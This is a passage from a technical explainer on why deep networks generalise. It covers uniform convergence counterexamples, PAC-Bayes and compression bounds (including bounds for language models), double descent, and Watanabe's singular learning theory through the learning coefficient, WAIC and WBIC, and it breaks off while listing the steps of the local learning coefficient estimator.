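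Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each example and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. A few of these numbers carry a clean signal about the label, and the other D are random noise, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, m. Training takes a single gradient step with all weights starting at zero. This step gives the signal numbers the right weights, but it also adds every training example's noise to the noise weights, with the sign set by that example's label.

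With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal adds 4 to the score of any example, where a positive score means a correct answer. The noise in a new example adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32·√(m/D). If D is 10,000 times m, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the classifier almost never errs on new examples. The weights contain a copy of the noise from each training example, so on a training example the noise adds about 32.

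If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but leave the signal and the labels unchanged, the noise contributes −32 instead of +32. The total is then about −28, and the classifier misclassifies all of these examples.

This reversed set is constructed to make one classifier fail, but the distribution is just as likely to produce it as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, for at least half of all samples neither the sample nor its reversal is excluded. Some of these samples yield a classifier with almost no true error and 100% error on the reversed set. The bound must be at least as large as that gap, so it can't be much below 1.

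An experiment with a ReLU network showed the same effect. The network had to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point was on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. It had 100,000 hidden units and was trained on m examples, with m between about 4,000 and 65,000. Test error fell roughly as 1/√m. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point, but ran between the spheres in most other places. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that generalise because they are simple on a large scale. They also conjecture that these functions have small irregularities near the training data, which make uniform convergence fail.

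This doesn't contradict the theorem that links finite VC dimension to learnability, although uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in that setting. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about learning every target under every distribution, while Nagarajan and Kolter study one algorithm on one distribution, where it may do well for reasons that uniform convergence doesn't capture.

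Other replies question how far the examples apply to real networks. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the construction a bit of a "straw man" because the training used no regularisation, which is meant to limit the size of the weights. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Nagarajan and Kolter replied that networks commonly generalise without regularisation, but still wanted the paper to say that regularisation could restore the guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that uniform convergence may work for regularised training. Another reviewer doubted the title's claim without giving an argument.

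A more technical reply is that the classifier does badly on the reversed set and well on new data, whereas the danger in machine learning is doing well on the training data and badly on new data. A bound that only limited how far true error can exceed training error could therefore escape the argument. PAC-Bayes bounds, which the next parts explain, are usually one-sided in this way, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the existing ones are also nearly vacuous in their examples. According to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, later attempts at truly one-sided bounds have had little practical success.

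In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a slightly different classifier with only a few parameters, and ordinary bounds work well for it. Those bounds don't carry over to the classifier that training produced. Most successful bounds for large networks have the same limitation, because they apply to a compressed or otherwise altered version of the trained network.

### Unequal shares of the risk

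A small change to the proof of the counting theorem can repair it. The original proof allows a total failure probability of δ and divides it equally among the hypotheses, so each gets δ/|H|, which is tiny when |H| is very large. But the union bound also allows unequal shares.

Before seeing any data, choose a prior P that gives each function f a weight P(f), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then give f the share δ·P(f). A function whose error is greater than ε_f fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−ε_f·m). Setting this equal to δ·P(f) and solving for ε_f gives

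ε_f = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, because the weights add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1−δ, every function that fits the whole sample has error at most its own ε_f.

With m = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and P(f) = 2^(−1000), the bound is (693.1 + 4.6)/10,000, or 7.0%. It would be the same even if the network could compute 2^59,342,880 other functions. Giving every function equal weight leads back to the counting theorem and its useless bound.

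The new bound is also uninformative on random labels, as it should be. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 images "yes" or "no", and their weights add up to 1, so the average weight is 2^(−10,000). A function that fits a typical random labelling can't have much more weight than that, so its error bound is about 69%, which is worse than guessing.

Wilson stresses that any prior chosen in advance gives a valid bound, and that a bad choice only makes the bound loose. The prior therefore doesn't have to be true, or even describe how the network learns. A common prior encodes functions as strings of bits and gives a function with a k-bit code the weight 2^(−k). If no code is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Someone who has trained a network can then compress it and put the size of the file into the formula.

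If the function makes some mistakes on the training set, Hoeffding's inequality replaces e^(−εm), as it did in the agnostic case. True error then exceeds training error by at most the square root of (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m). With the same numbers as before, the gap is at most 18.7 percentage points.

### PAC-Bayes and the marginal likelihood

A single function may have very little prior weight even when many similar functions fit the data equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, take advantage of this. They apply to a learner that picks its function at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. They replace the term ln(1/P(f)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q. This divergence measures how far the data have moved the learner from its prior.

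If every function in Q fits the training set, the form of the theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use becomes

−ln(1−ε) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ))/(m−1),

where ε is the average error of functions drawn from Q. The choice of Q that makes the bound smallest is the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). The ratio Q(f)/P(f) is then always 1/P(S), so the divergence is simply ln(1/P(S)).

P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the total prior weight of all the functions that fit the examples. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, which is central to Watanabe's theory. Suppose 2^100 functions fit the 10,000 examples, each with a prior weight of 2^(−1000). Their total weight is 2^(−900), so the bound on their average error is 6.2%. The simpler formula gives a bound of 7.0% for any one of them.

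Valle Pérez and colleagues used the prior P(f) that comes from drawing a network's parameters at random. They couldn't estimate P(S) by sampling, because random networks almost never fit 10,000 labels. Instead they used the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a Gaussian process, for which P(S) can be approximated. They divided the ten classes of each image collection into two groups of five and trained on 10,000 images. One of the collections, Fashion-MNIST, consists of pictures of clothing. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.

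| Data set | Network | True error (%) | PAC-Bayes bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bounds are between 1.5 and 6 times the true error, and one exceeds the 50% error expected from random guessing. But they rank the three data sets correctly by difficulty and, like the true error, rise when random labels replace some of the training labels. The figure of 13.4% implies a marginal likelihood of roughly 2^(−2,000), which is tiny but far larger than the 2^(−10,000) of an average labelling.

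The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, but the errors were measured on networks trained with a variant of SGD. To apply the theorem to these networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the parameter settings with zero training error. They also rely on the Gaussian process approximation and a numerical method to compute P(S), so their figures are estimates of a bound, not strict guarantees for the trained networks.

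### From digits to language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds on the error of networks with many more parameters than training examples. The bounds applied to stochastic networks, whose weights vary randomly around the trained values. They were below 1 for MNIST with its true labels but vacuous for noisy labels. By 2022 Sanae Lotfi and co-authors could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Wilson calls that fairly respectable performance for this data set.

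Language models raised a further difficulty, because the bounds assume independent examples and the tokens in a text depend on one another. Treating whole documents as the examples solves this but makes useful bounds much harder to obtain, because a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lotfi and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds this way, but had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced their performance.

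The alternative is to count tokens. Finzi and colleagues ask how well the model would predict if each token of the training text were drawn afresh while the text before it stayed the same. This is a narrower question than how well it predicts new documents, but it lets every token count as evidence. They tested their bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Each model had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing.

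They measure loss in nats per token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over tokens. The size of the bound depends mainly on the complexity per token, C, which is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. In their example each parameter takes 3 bits, so C is about 0.1, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The bound adds about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. Most of this comes from C·ln(50,000), and the rest from smaller terms for variation in the loss, smoothing the predictions and storing the parameters at low precision. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the guaranteed 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

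*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description by recording how to train a model instead of recording its parameters. At each step, a "student" model generates many candidate batches of text from a random seed. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, picks one so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. A recipient who already has the starting student and the seed needs only the list of choices to rerun the training and get an identical student, so the list is a complete description of it. Each choice takes few bits to record when teacher and student nearly agree.

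This brings the description down to about one bit per parameter for language models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio. In the earlier example, that would shrink the gap from about 1.8 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues obtain the best bounds so far for models with a billion parameters, lower than those from a hypothetical method that stores each parameter in 4 bits without losing accuracy. The bounds also improve with scale, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. At a given loss, larger models even have shorter total descriptions than smaller ones. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then rose, in line with the gradual overfitting that repetition causes.

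The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher that learned from real text. A developer with an existing model can therefore get a bound only for a student trained to imitate it.

Other work describes only what changes after the main training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models trained further on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The original model is already fixed, so the code needs to describe only the update to its parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies methods that leave the parameters alone and search for a better instruction. Even this search can overfit. There are so many possible prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 that, if all prompts are weighted equally, a perfect score on 1,000 examples guarantees only that the error is at most about 55% at δ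 = 0.01. The proposed remedy is again a more informative prior.

### Soft preferences and double descent

Wilson argues that these bounds remove much of the mystery about deep learning. The older theory suggests preventing overfitting by restricting the hypothesis class, whereas the prior-weighted bound suggests leaving the class as large as one likes and preferring some functions to others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson fitted polynomials to samples of different sizes from three functions of differing complexity. In every case, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increased for higher powers did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial.

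Wilson applies the same reasoning to double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls at first and then rises, as textbooks predict. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors brought this pattern to wide attention in 2019, but Manfred Opper and others had described it thirty years earlier.

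Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose each input feature is the target value plus some independent noise. With as many features as examples, typically only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it may need large weights of opposite sign to fit the noise. With many more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The usual method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the weight over many features, so much of their noise cancels out. The larger model therefore gives a smoother fit, even though it could represent more complicated ones. Wilson reports the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as its layers grew wider. As the error fell for the second time, the data firmly determined fewer directions in parameter space. Lotfi and co-authors found that larger networks in this range fit the data about equally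 well but compress better, so PAC-Bayes bounds fall along with the error.

These bounds don't explain why training favours compressible functions. If someone manages to compress a trained network, a compression bound shows that the network should do well on new data, but it doesn't predict that training will produce a compressible network. Wilson acknowledges this, and calls it a fascinating open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible functions.

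The bounds are also of little use for estimating a network's error, because an ordinary test set gives a much tighter estimate, whatever the network's size. The bounds are useful for relating performance to something measurable about the network and its training data. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* is more pessimistic than Wilson. It argues that a satisfactory explanation must deal with what SGD does on particular data, including the small irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter found, and that nobody has yet produced such an explanation.

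## What does Watanabe's singular learning theory prove?

The PAC-Bayes bound depends on the marginal likelihood, the average probability that randomly drawn parameters give to the training data. Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for how this quantity changes as the number of examples, n, grows. The formula replaces half the parameter count, which is used in older statistics, with a number called the learning coefficient, λ.

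The theory treats a network as a statistical model, which gives each possible example x a probability p(x|w) that depends on the parameters w. A network that outputs a number becomes such a model if we assume the correct answer is its output plus random noise. The loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) on a new example, in nats. For any parameters w₀ that minimise the loss, the excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀).

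### Where ordinary large-sample statistics fails

Classical theory applies to regular models. A regular model has a single best parameter setting, and its excess loss rises like the square of the distance from that setting in every direction. Its Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small parameter changes alter the model's probabilities, is therefore invertible.

After n examples, the data have more or less ruled out settings whose excess loss is well above 1/n. In a regular model, the settings that remain lie within about 1/√n of the best one in each of d directions, so their volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of this volume is (d/2) log n. Adding the loss on the training data gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 as an approximation to the free energy, minus the log of the marginal likelihood:

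F ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Here L_n is the average loss on the n training examples and ŵ is the setting that makes it smallest.

Now take a very small network that computes f(x) = abx, with one weight in each of two layers. If the true slope is 6, then (a, b) = (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) are all perfect, and so is every other point on the curve ab = 6. If the true slope is 0, the perfect settings form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The Fisher matrix is proportional to

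[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero everywhere. No amount of data can tell the points on the curve apart. BIC charges this model log n for its two parameters but charges the model f(x) = cx only half as much, although both models contain exactly the same functions.

Statisticians call a model singular if it isn't regular. Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that layers and hidden variables usually make a model singular. In a ReLU network, for example, the function stays the same if you double all the weights into a hidden unit, along with its added constant, and halve the weights out of it. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of such a network is not invertible at any non-trivial setting of its weights. They also point out that the derivation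 of BIC assumes a regular model, so it is a mathematical mistake to argue against deep networks because BIC would almost always reject them for their large d.

### Measuring complexity by volume

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from the volume of nearly optimal parameters. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that a randomly drawn setting has an excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

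where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model the nearly optimal settings fill a small ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), λ is d/2 and m is 1. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the standard gets stricter.

The table gives V(ε) for four simple excess losses, with each parameter drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

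| Excess loss K | d/2 | λ | m | Share with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |

For w², K < ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, which has probability √ε. For w⁴, the limits are ±ε^(1/4), so the probability is ε^(1/4). Apart from a constant factor, (w₁w₂)² is the excess loss of the network abx when the true slope is 0. The nearly optimal settings then form a cross around the two axes, which covers a fraction √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the square. The power of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the extra logarithm gives m = 2. If the true slope isn't 0, the perfect settings form a smooth curve, and λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

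The same two numbers come from the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the density of the prior. For w² the integral is 1/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. For w⁴ it is 1/(4z + 1), with a pole at −1/4, and for (w₁w₂)² it is 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −1/2. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) the general rule is that the largest pole is at −λ and has order m. An integral transform converts the zeta function into the density of K near zero, and so into the volume V(ε).

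If the excess loss depends on only d′ of the directions around an optimum, and rises quadratically in each, λ is d′/2. This is why Murfet and colleagues describe 2λ as the effective number of parameters, although it needn't be a whole number. A small λ is different from a "flat" minimum, which is popularly thought to make networks generalise, if flatness means low curvature. Changing the excess loss from w² to 100w² makes the curve a hundred times steeper but changes only the constant c, not λ, whereas changing it from w² to w⁴ halves λ.

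If the prior is positive at the best settings, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard way to express ignorance in statistics, doesn't meet this condition because it is zero at singular points. Watanabe notes that using it in a singular model makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage.

### What resolution of singularities does in the proof

It is much harder to find the volume directly when the set of best settings has many crossings and cusps. Watanabe's proof relies on a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which the excess loss is locally a product of powers,

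K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior, including the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, is a positive function times |u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d|. The zeta function then breaks up into one-variable integrals like those above. A variable u_j contributes a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j), so λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all the variables and all the patches of coordinates needed to cover the best settings. The multiplicity m is the largest number of variables that reach this minimum in one patch.

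If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², we can set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv in the region where |w₁| ≥ |w₂|. The excess loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the stretching factor is |u|. The power of u is 2 in the loss and 1 in the stretching factor, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as it should be for a regular model with two parameters.

Watanabe works through a small neural network with three parameters and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of the four patches, the substitution a = r, b = s, c = rs(st − 1) turns this into r²s⁴(t² + 1), with stretching factor |rs²|. The variable r gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and s gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No patch gives a smaller value, so λ is 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters. Other valid choices of coordinates give the same λ and m.

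The new coordinates also help handle the randomness of the sample. The excess loss measured on the training data differs from K by a random amount of about √(K/n). For settings with K near 1/n, this difference is as large as K itself, so Watanabe has to account for it in the proof. To do so, he has to divide it by √K, which gives 0/0 at the best settings. In Hironaka's coordinates the quotient is well defined even there, and it approaches a Gaussian process as n grows.

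### The free energy and the generalisation error

Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, contains the two main theorems. They assume that:

- the examples are independent draws from one distribution;
- the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, and the prior is smooth and positive around the best settings;
- the log-probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that a power series represents them near each point;
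- all the best settings give the same probabilities, and near them the variance of the excess loss on single examples is at most a constant times its mean.

The variance condition always holds if the model contains the true distribution. Smooth units such as tanh are analytic, but ReLU units have a corner at zero and need separate treatment.

Under these assumptions, the free energy is

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

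The λ log n term has the same origin as the penalty in BIC. The settings that still fit well after n examples are roughly those with K below 1/n, and their prior probability is V(1/n), or about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this probability gives the terms in λ and m. For the three-parameter network and 10,000 examples, λ log n is 6.9 nats, while the BIC penalty is 13.8. BIC therefore underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

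The other theorem is about prediction. A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting of the parameters. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on a new example, G_n, satisfies

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n.

The link with the free energy comes from the rule for conditional probability. The probability that the learner gives to example n + 1 is the marginal likelihood of all n + 1 examples divided by that of the first n. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging gives

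E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n].

When n increases to n + 1, the term n·L(w₀) in the formula for F grows by L(w₀). The term λ·log n grows by about λ/n, and the log log term changes by only about 1/(n log n). This shows where λ/n comes from, but it isn't a full proof, because the formula doesn't determine how the bounded remainder changes. Watanabe completes the proof by calculating the predictions from the posterior directly.

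After 1,000 examples, the three-parameter network has an expected excess loss of 0.00075 nats, compared with 0.0015 nats for a regular model with three parameters. The network therefore needs half as many examples as the regular model to get within a given distance of the best possible loss.

The theorem applies only to Bayesian averaging. If the learner uses the single setting that fits the training data best, the excess loss is about C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process. In regular models C equals λ, but in singular models it is generally larger. Murfet and colleagues tested this on small ReLU networks. Averaging over settings of only the last layer or two, with the other weights fixed, gave lower generalisation error than using a single setting. The Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a bell curve around one optimum, gave errors at least ten times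 those of the other methods.

### When a less accurate region wins

A large network has many regions of fairly good parameters, each with its own lowest loss L_k and its own coefficient λ_k. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) the free energy is approximately that of the best region,

F_n ≈ the smallest value of n·L_k + λ_k log n,

and the posterior probability of a region falls exponentially with its own free energy. Extra loss costs an amount proportional to n, whereas complexity costs only log n, so the balance shifts as data accumulate.

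Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.52 and λ = 5, and a more accurate but more complex region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50.

| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 554.5 | 845.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,246.1 | 5,460.5 |
| 20,000 | 10,449.5 | 10,495.2 |
| 25,000 | 13,050.6 | 13,006.3 |
| 100,000 | 52,057.6 | 50,575.6 |

The two regions have equal posterior probability at about 22,550 examples. At 20,000 examples the simple region is more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as the accurate one, and at 25,000 the accurate region is more probable by a similar factor. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition.

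The region with the most posterior probability isn't always the one that predicts best. A learner confined to region k would have an expected loss of about L_k + λ_k/n. In this example the accurate but more complex region predicts better from about 2,250 examples onwards, since 45/n is then less than 0.02. With 10,000 examples its loss would be 0.505 and that of the simple region 0.5205, yet nearly all the posterior probability is still in the simple region. This is because the free energy adds up the losses from predicting each example in turn, including the early ones, when the accurate region did badly.

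### Estimating the loss from the training data

Using these formulas requires knowing λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's 2018 book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, develops methods that avoid this problem, many of which go back to papers from around 2010. These methods use another quantity, the singular fluctuation, ν, which can be estimated from the training data. Each training example's log-probability varies between parameters drawn from the posterior, and V_n is the sum of these variances over all n examples. As n grows, the expected value of V_n approaches 2ν.

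The expected training loss of the Bayesian learner, T_n, is

E[T_n] = L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n + terms smaller than 1/n.

Training loss is therefore lower than generalisation loss by 2ν/n on average. Adding V_n/n to the training loss makes up the difference, and the result is the widely applicable information criterion,

WAIC = T_n + V_n/n.

The criterion has expected value L(w₀) + λ/n, the same as the expected generalisation loss. We can compute it without knowing λ or ν. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, so the correction is d/n, as in Hirotugu Akaike's much older criterion, AIC.

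Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss by predicting each example from the other n − 1. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proves that, for ordinary Bayesian learning, this estimate differs from WAIC only by an amount of order 1/n². It also proves that if we measure both errors relative to the best setting, the cross-validation error and the true generalisation error add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. So when a sample makes the cross-validation error lower than average, the true error is higher than average.

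The paper illustrates these results with an experiment on a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, which has 18 weights. The true function needed only one hidden unit. Watanabe drew 100 training sets of 200 examples each and approximated the posterior by random sampling.

| Average relative to the best setting | Regular theory | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation loss | 0.045 | 0.0264 |
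| Training loss | −0.045 | −0.0511 |
| Cross-validation | 0.045 | 0.0298 |
| WAIC | 0.045 | 0.0278 |

From these runs Watanabe estimated that λ is about 5.6 and ν about 7.9, whereas both would be 9 in a regular model. Across the training sets, WAIC and cross-validation had a correlation of 0.996. Cross-validation and the true generalisation loss had a negative correlation, as the fixed sum implies, of −0.854.

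The deviance information criterion, a common alternative, failed badly, averaging −35.1. It uses the average parameter's predictions, which may be poor in a singular model. In the network abx with a true slope of 1, for example, the parameters (2, ½) and (−2, −½) both give the true slope, but their average is (0, 0), which predicts 0 for every input.

WAIC estimates the generalisation loss. To estimate the free energy, Watanabe introduced a different criterion, WBIC. It uses a flattened posterior, in which each parameter's likelihood is raised to a power β less than 1. Under this posterior the average of n times the excess training loss is close to λ/β. Choosing β = 1/log n, or about 0.11 for 10,000 examples, makes it λ log n. The average of n·L_n(w) is then

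WBIC = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n + an error of order √(log n),

which agrees with the free energy in its two largest terms. Computing the free energy exactly would require sampling at many values of β, while WBIC needs only one. Comparing the averages at two values of β gives an estimate of λ itself, and researchers have adapted this idea to trained networks.

### Targets outside the model

Real data seldom come from a distribution that the model can match exactly. In a regular model, this mismatch leaves λ at d/2 but changes ν, so AIC no longer gives the right correction, while WAIC still does.

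In a singular model, the formulas still hold if the variance condition holds. The condition can fail when the truth is equally far from two different functions that the model can represent. Both functions have the same expected loss, but on any given sample one of them fits better, and the gap in total loss grows like √n. This gap grows faster than λ log n, so the free energy follows a different formula. Even when the condition holds, theorists have exact values of λ almost only for targets that the model can match.

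Watanabe's theory also assumes that the examples are independent. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) describe extending it to dependent data as an open research direction.

### Exact values for networks

The best-understood networks are linear ones, which have no non-linear operation between layers. A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by a product of two matrices, and statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found its learning coefficient λ for all layer sizes in 2005. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the value when the input, hidden and output layers all have k units and the true function is zero. It is 3k²/8 if k is even and (3k² + 1)/8 if k is odd.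 With k = 10 the network has 200 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 100, but this network has λ = 37.5. For k = 1 the formula gives 1/2, which matches the value for the network abx.

Once the hidden layer is wide enough, widening it further does not increase λ. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 1,000 hidden units, there are 20,000 parameters but λ is 50, the same as for an ordinary regression that estimates the 100 entries of the product matrix directly.

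In 2024, Aoyagi published the exact coefficients for linear networks of any depth. The simplest case, with one unit in each of L layers, can be solved with the zeta function alone. If the true slope is 0, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂…w_L)² and the zeta function to 1/(2z + 1)^L, so λ is 1/2 at any depth and m is L. If all the layers share a single weight w, the excess loss is proportional to w^(2L), so λ is 1/(2L) and falls as the network gets deeper. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that extra layers can also lower λ in networks that repeat weights and have units that raise their input to a power.

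Aoyagi obtained exact values of λ for tanh networks with one input and one hidden layer. If the network has H hidden units and one output, and the true function is zero, then λ is √H/2 when H is a perfect square, whereas half the parameter count is H. A network with 100 hidden units therefore has 200 weights but a λ of only 5.

The Taylor series of tanh explains why this value is so low. A hidden unit with input weight b and output weight a contributes abx − ab³x³/3 + 2ab⁵x⁵/15 − …. For the network to equal the zero function, the total coefficient of each power of x must be zero. But if the input weights are small, the coefficients of the higher powers are already tiny, so requiring them to be zero barely restricts the parameters.

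Kurumadani's upper bound extends this reasoning to other smooth activation functions and to several inputs and outputs. Kurumadani compares the calculation to shopping on a budget. The items are the coefficients that the network must make vanish, and the price of each is the power to which the input weights appear in it. The budget is the number of input weights on hidden units that the target doesn't need, and the shopper wants one item for each output weight on those units. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last. The upper bound on λ is half the number of items bought plus half the number of weights on the units that the target does need.

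With one input, one output, nine hidden units and a zero target, the sizes of the chosen items can total at most 9. For tanh the sizes are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so exactly three items fit and the bound on λ is 1.5, which is its exact value. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so three items and a third of a fourth fit, and λ is at most 1.67.

For the 18-weight network in Watanabe's experiment, the same rule gives a bound of 6, slightly above the estimate of 5.6 and well below 9. However, Kurumadani assumes bounded inputs, and the experiment drew them from a normal distribution. The bound isn't always tight. For the linear network with ten units in each layer and a zero target, the bound is 50 and the true value is 37.5.

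Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an exact method for computing the learning coefficient λ of any two-parameter model whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial near the optimum. The method starts by plotting each term's exponents as a point. For w₁² + w₂⁴ the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the line between them crosses the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3). The coefficient is the reciprocal of the coordinate at the crossing, so λ is 3/4.

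The plot can mislead if the coordinates are badly chosen. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², it gives λ = 1, but using v = w₁ + w₂ as a coordinate turns the loss into v² and gives the correct value, λ = 1/2. Earlier versions of the method could keep changing coordinates forever. The new algorithm always stops, and it is the first proven to give the exact coefficient for every polynomial in two variables. It can't handle larger networks, but researchers can use its answers to check the sampling methods they use for those networks.

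## Can the learning coefficient be measured in trained networks?

Theorists know the exact learning coefficient λ only for special cases such as linear networks. λ also describes all the best parameter settings together, whereas training ends at one setting, which may not be among the best. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of λ for a single setting and gives a way to estimate it by sampling. Researchers have since used these estimates to follow networks through training and to choose training data that changes what a network learns.

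### A coefficient for one solution

Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L. Let B be a ball around w* in which no setting has a lower loss than w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in B whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls like ε^λ(w*), up to a logarithmic factor like the one before, and the exponent λ(w*) is called the local learning coefficient. Without the logarithmic factor, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ(w*), so it takes λ(w*) more bits to specify a setting whose loss is within the smaller tolerance.

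Watanabe's λ is the smallest local coefficient among the best settings. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the coefficient of any region is likewise the smallest coefficient of any point inside it, so anyone who measures a local coefficient has to choose how far around the solution to look.

The local learning coefficient, λ(w*), doesn't depend on the choice of parameterisation. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit without changing the network's function alters the curvature of the loss, and therefore any flatness measure based on curvature, but it doesn't change λ(w*).

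### Sampling around the trained parameters

The estimator is a local form of WBIC, Watanabe's method of approximating the free energy from the average loss under a flattened posterior. It has four steps:

1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record the training loss L_n(w*).
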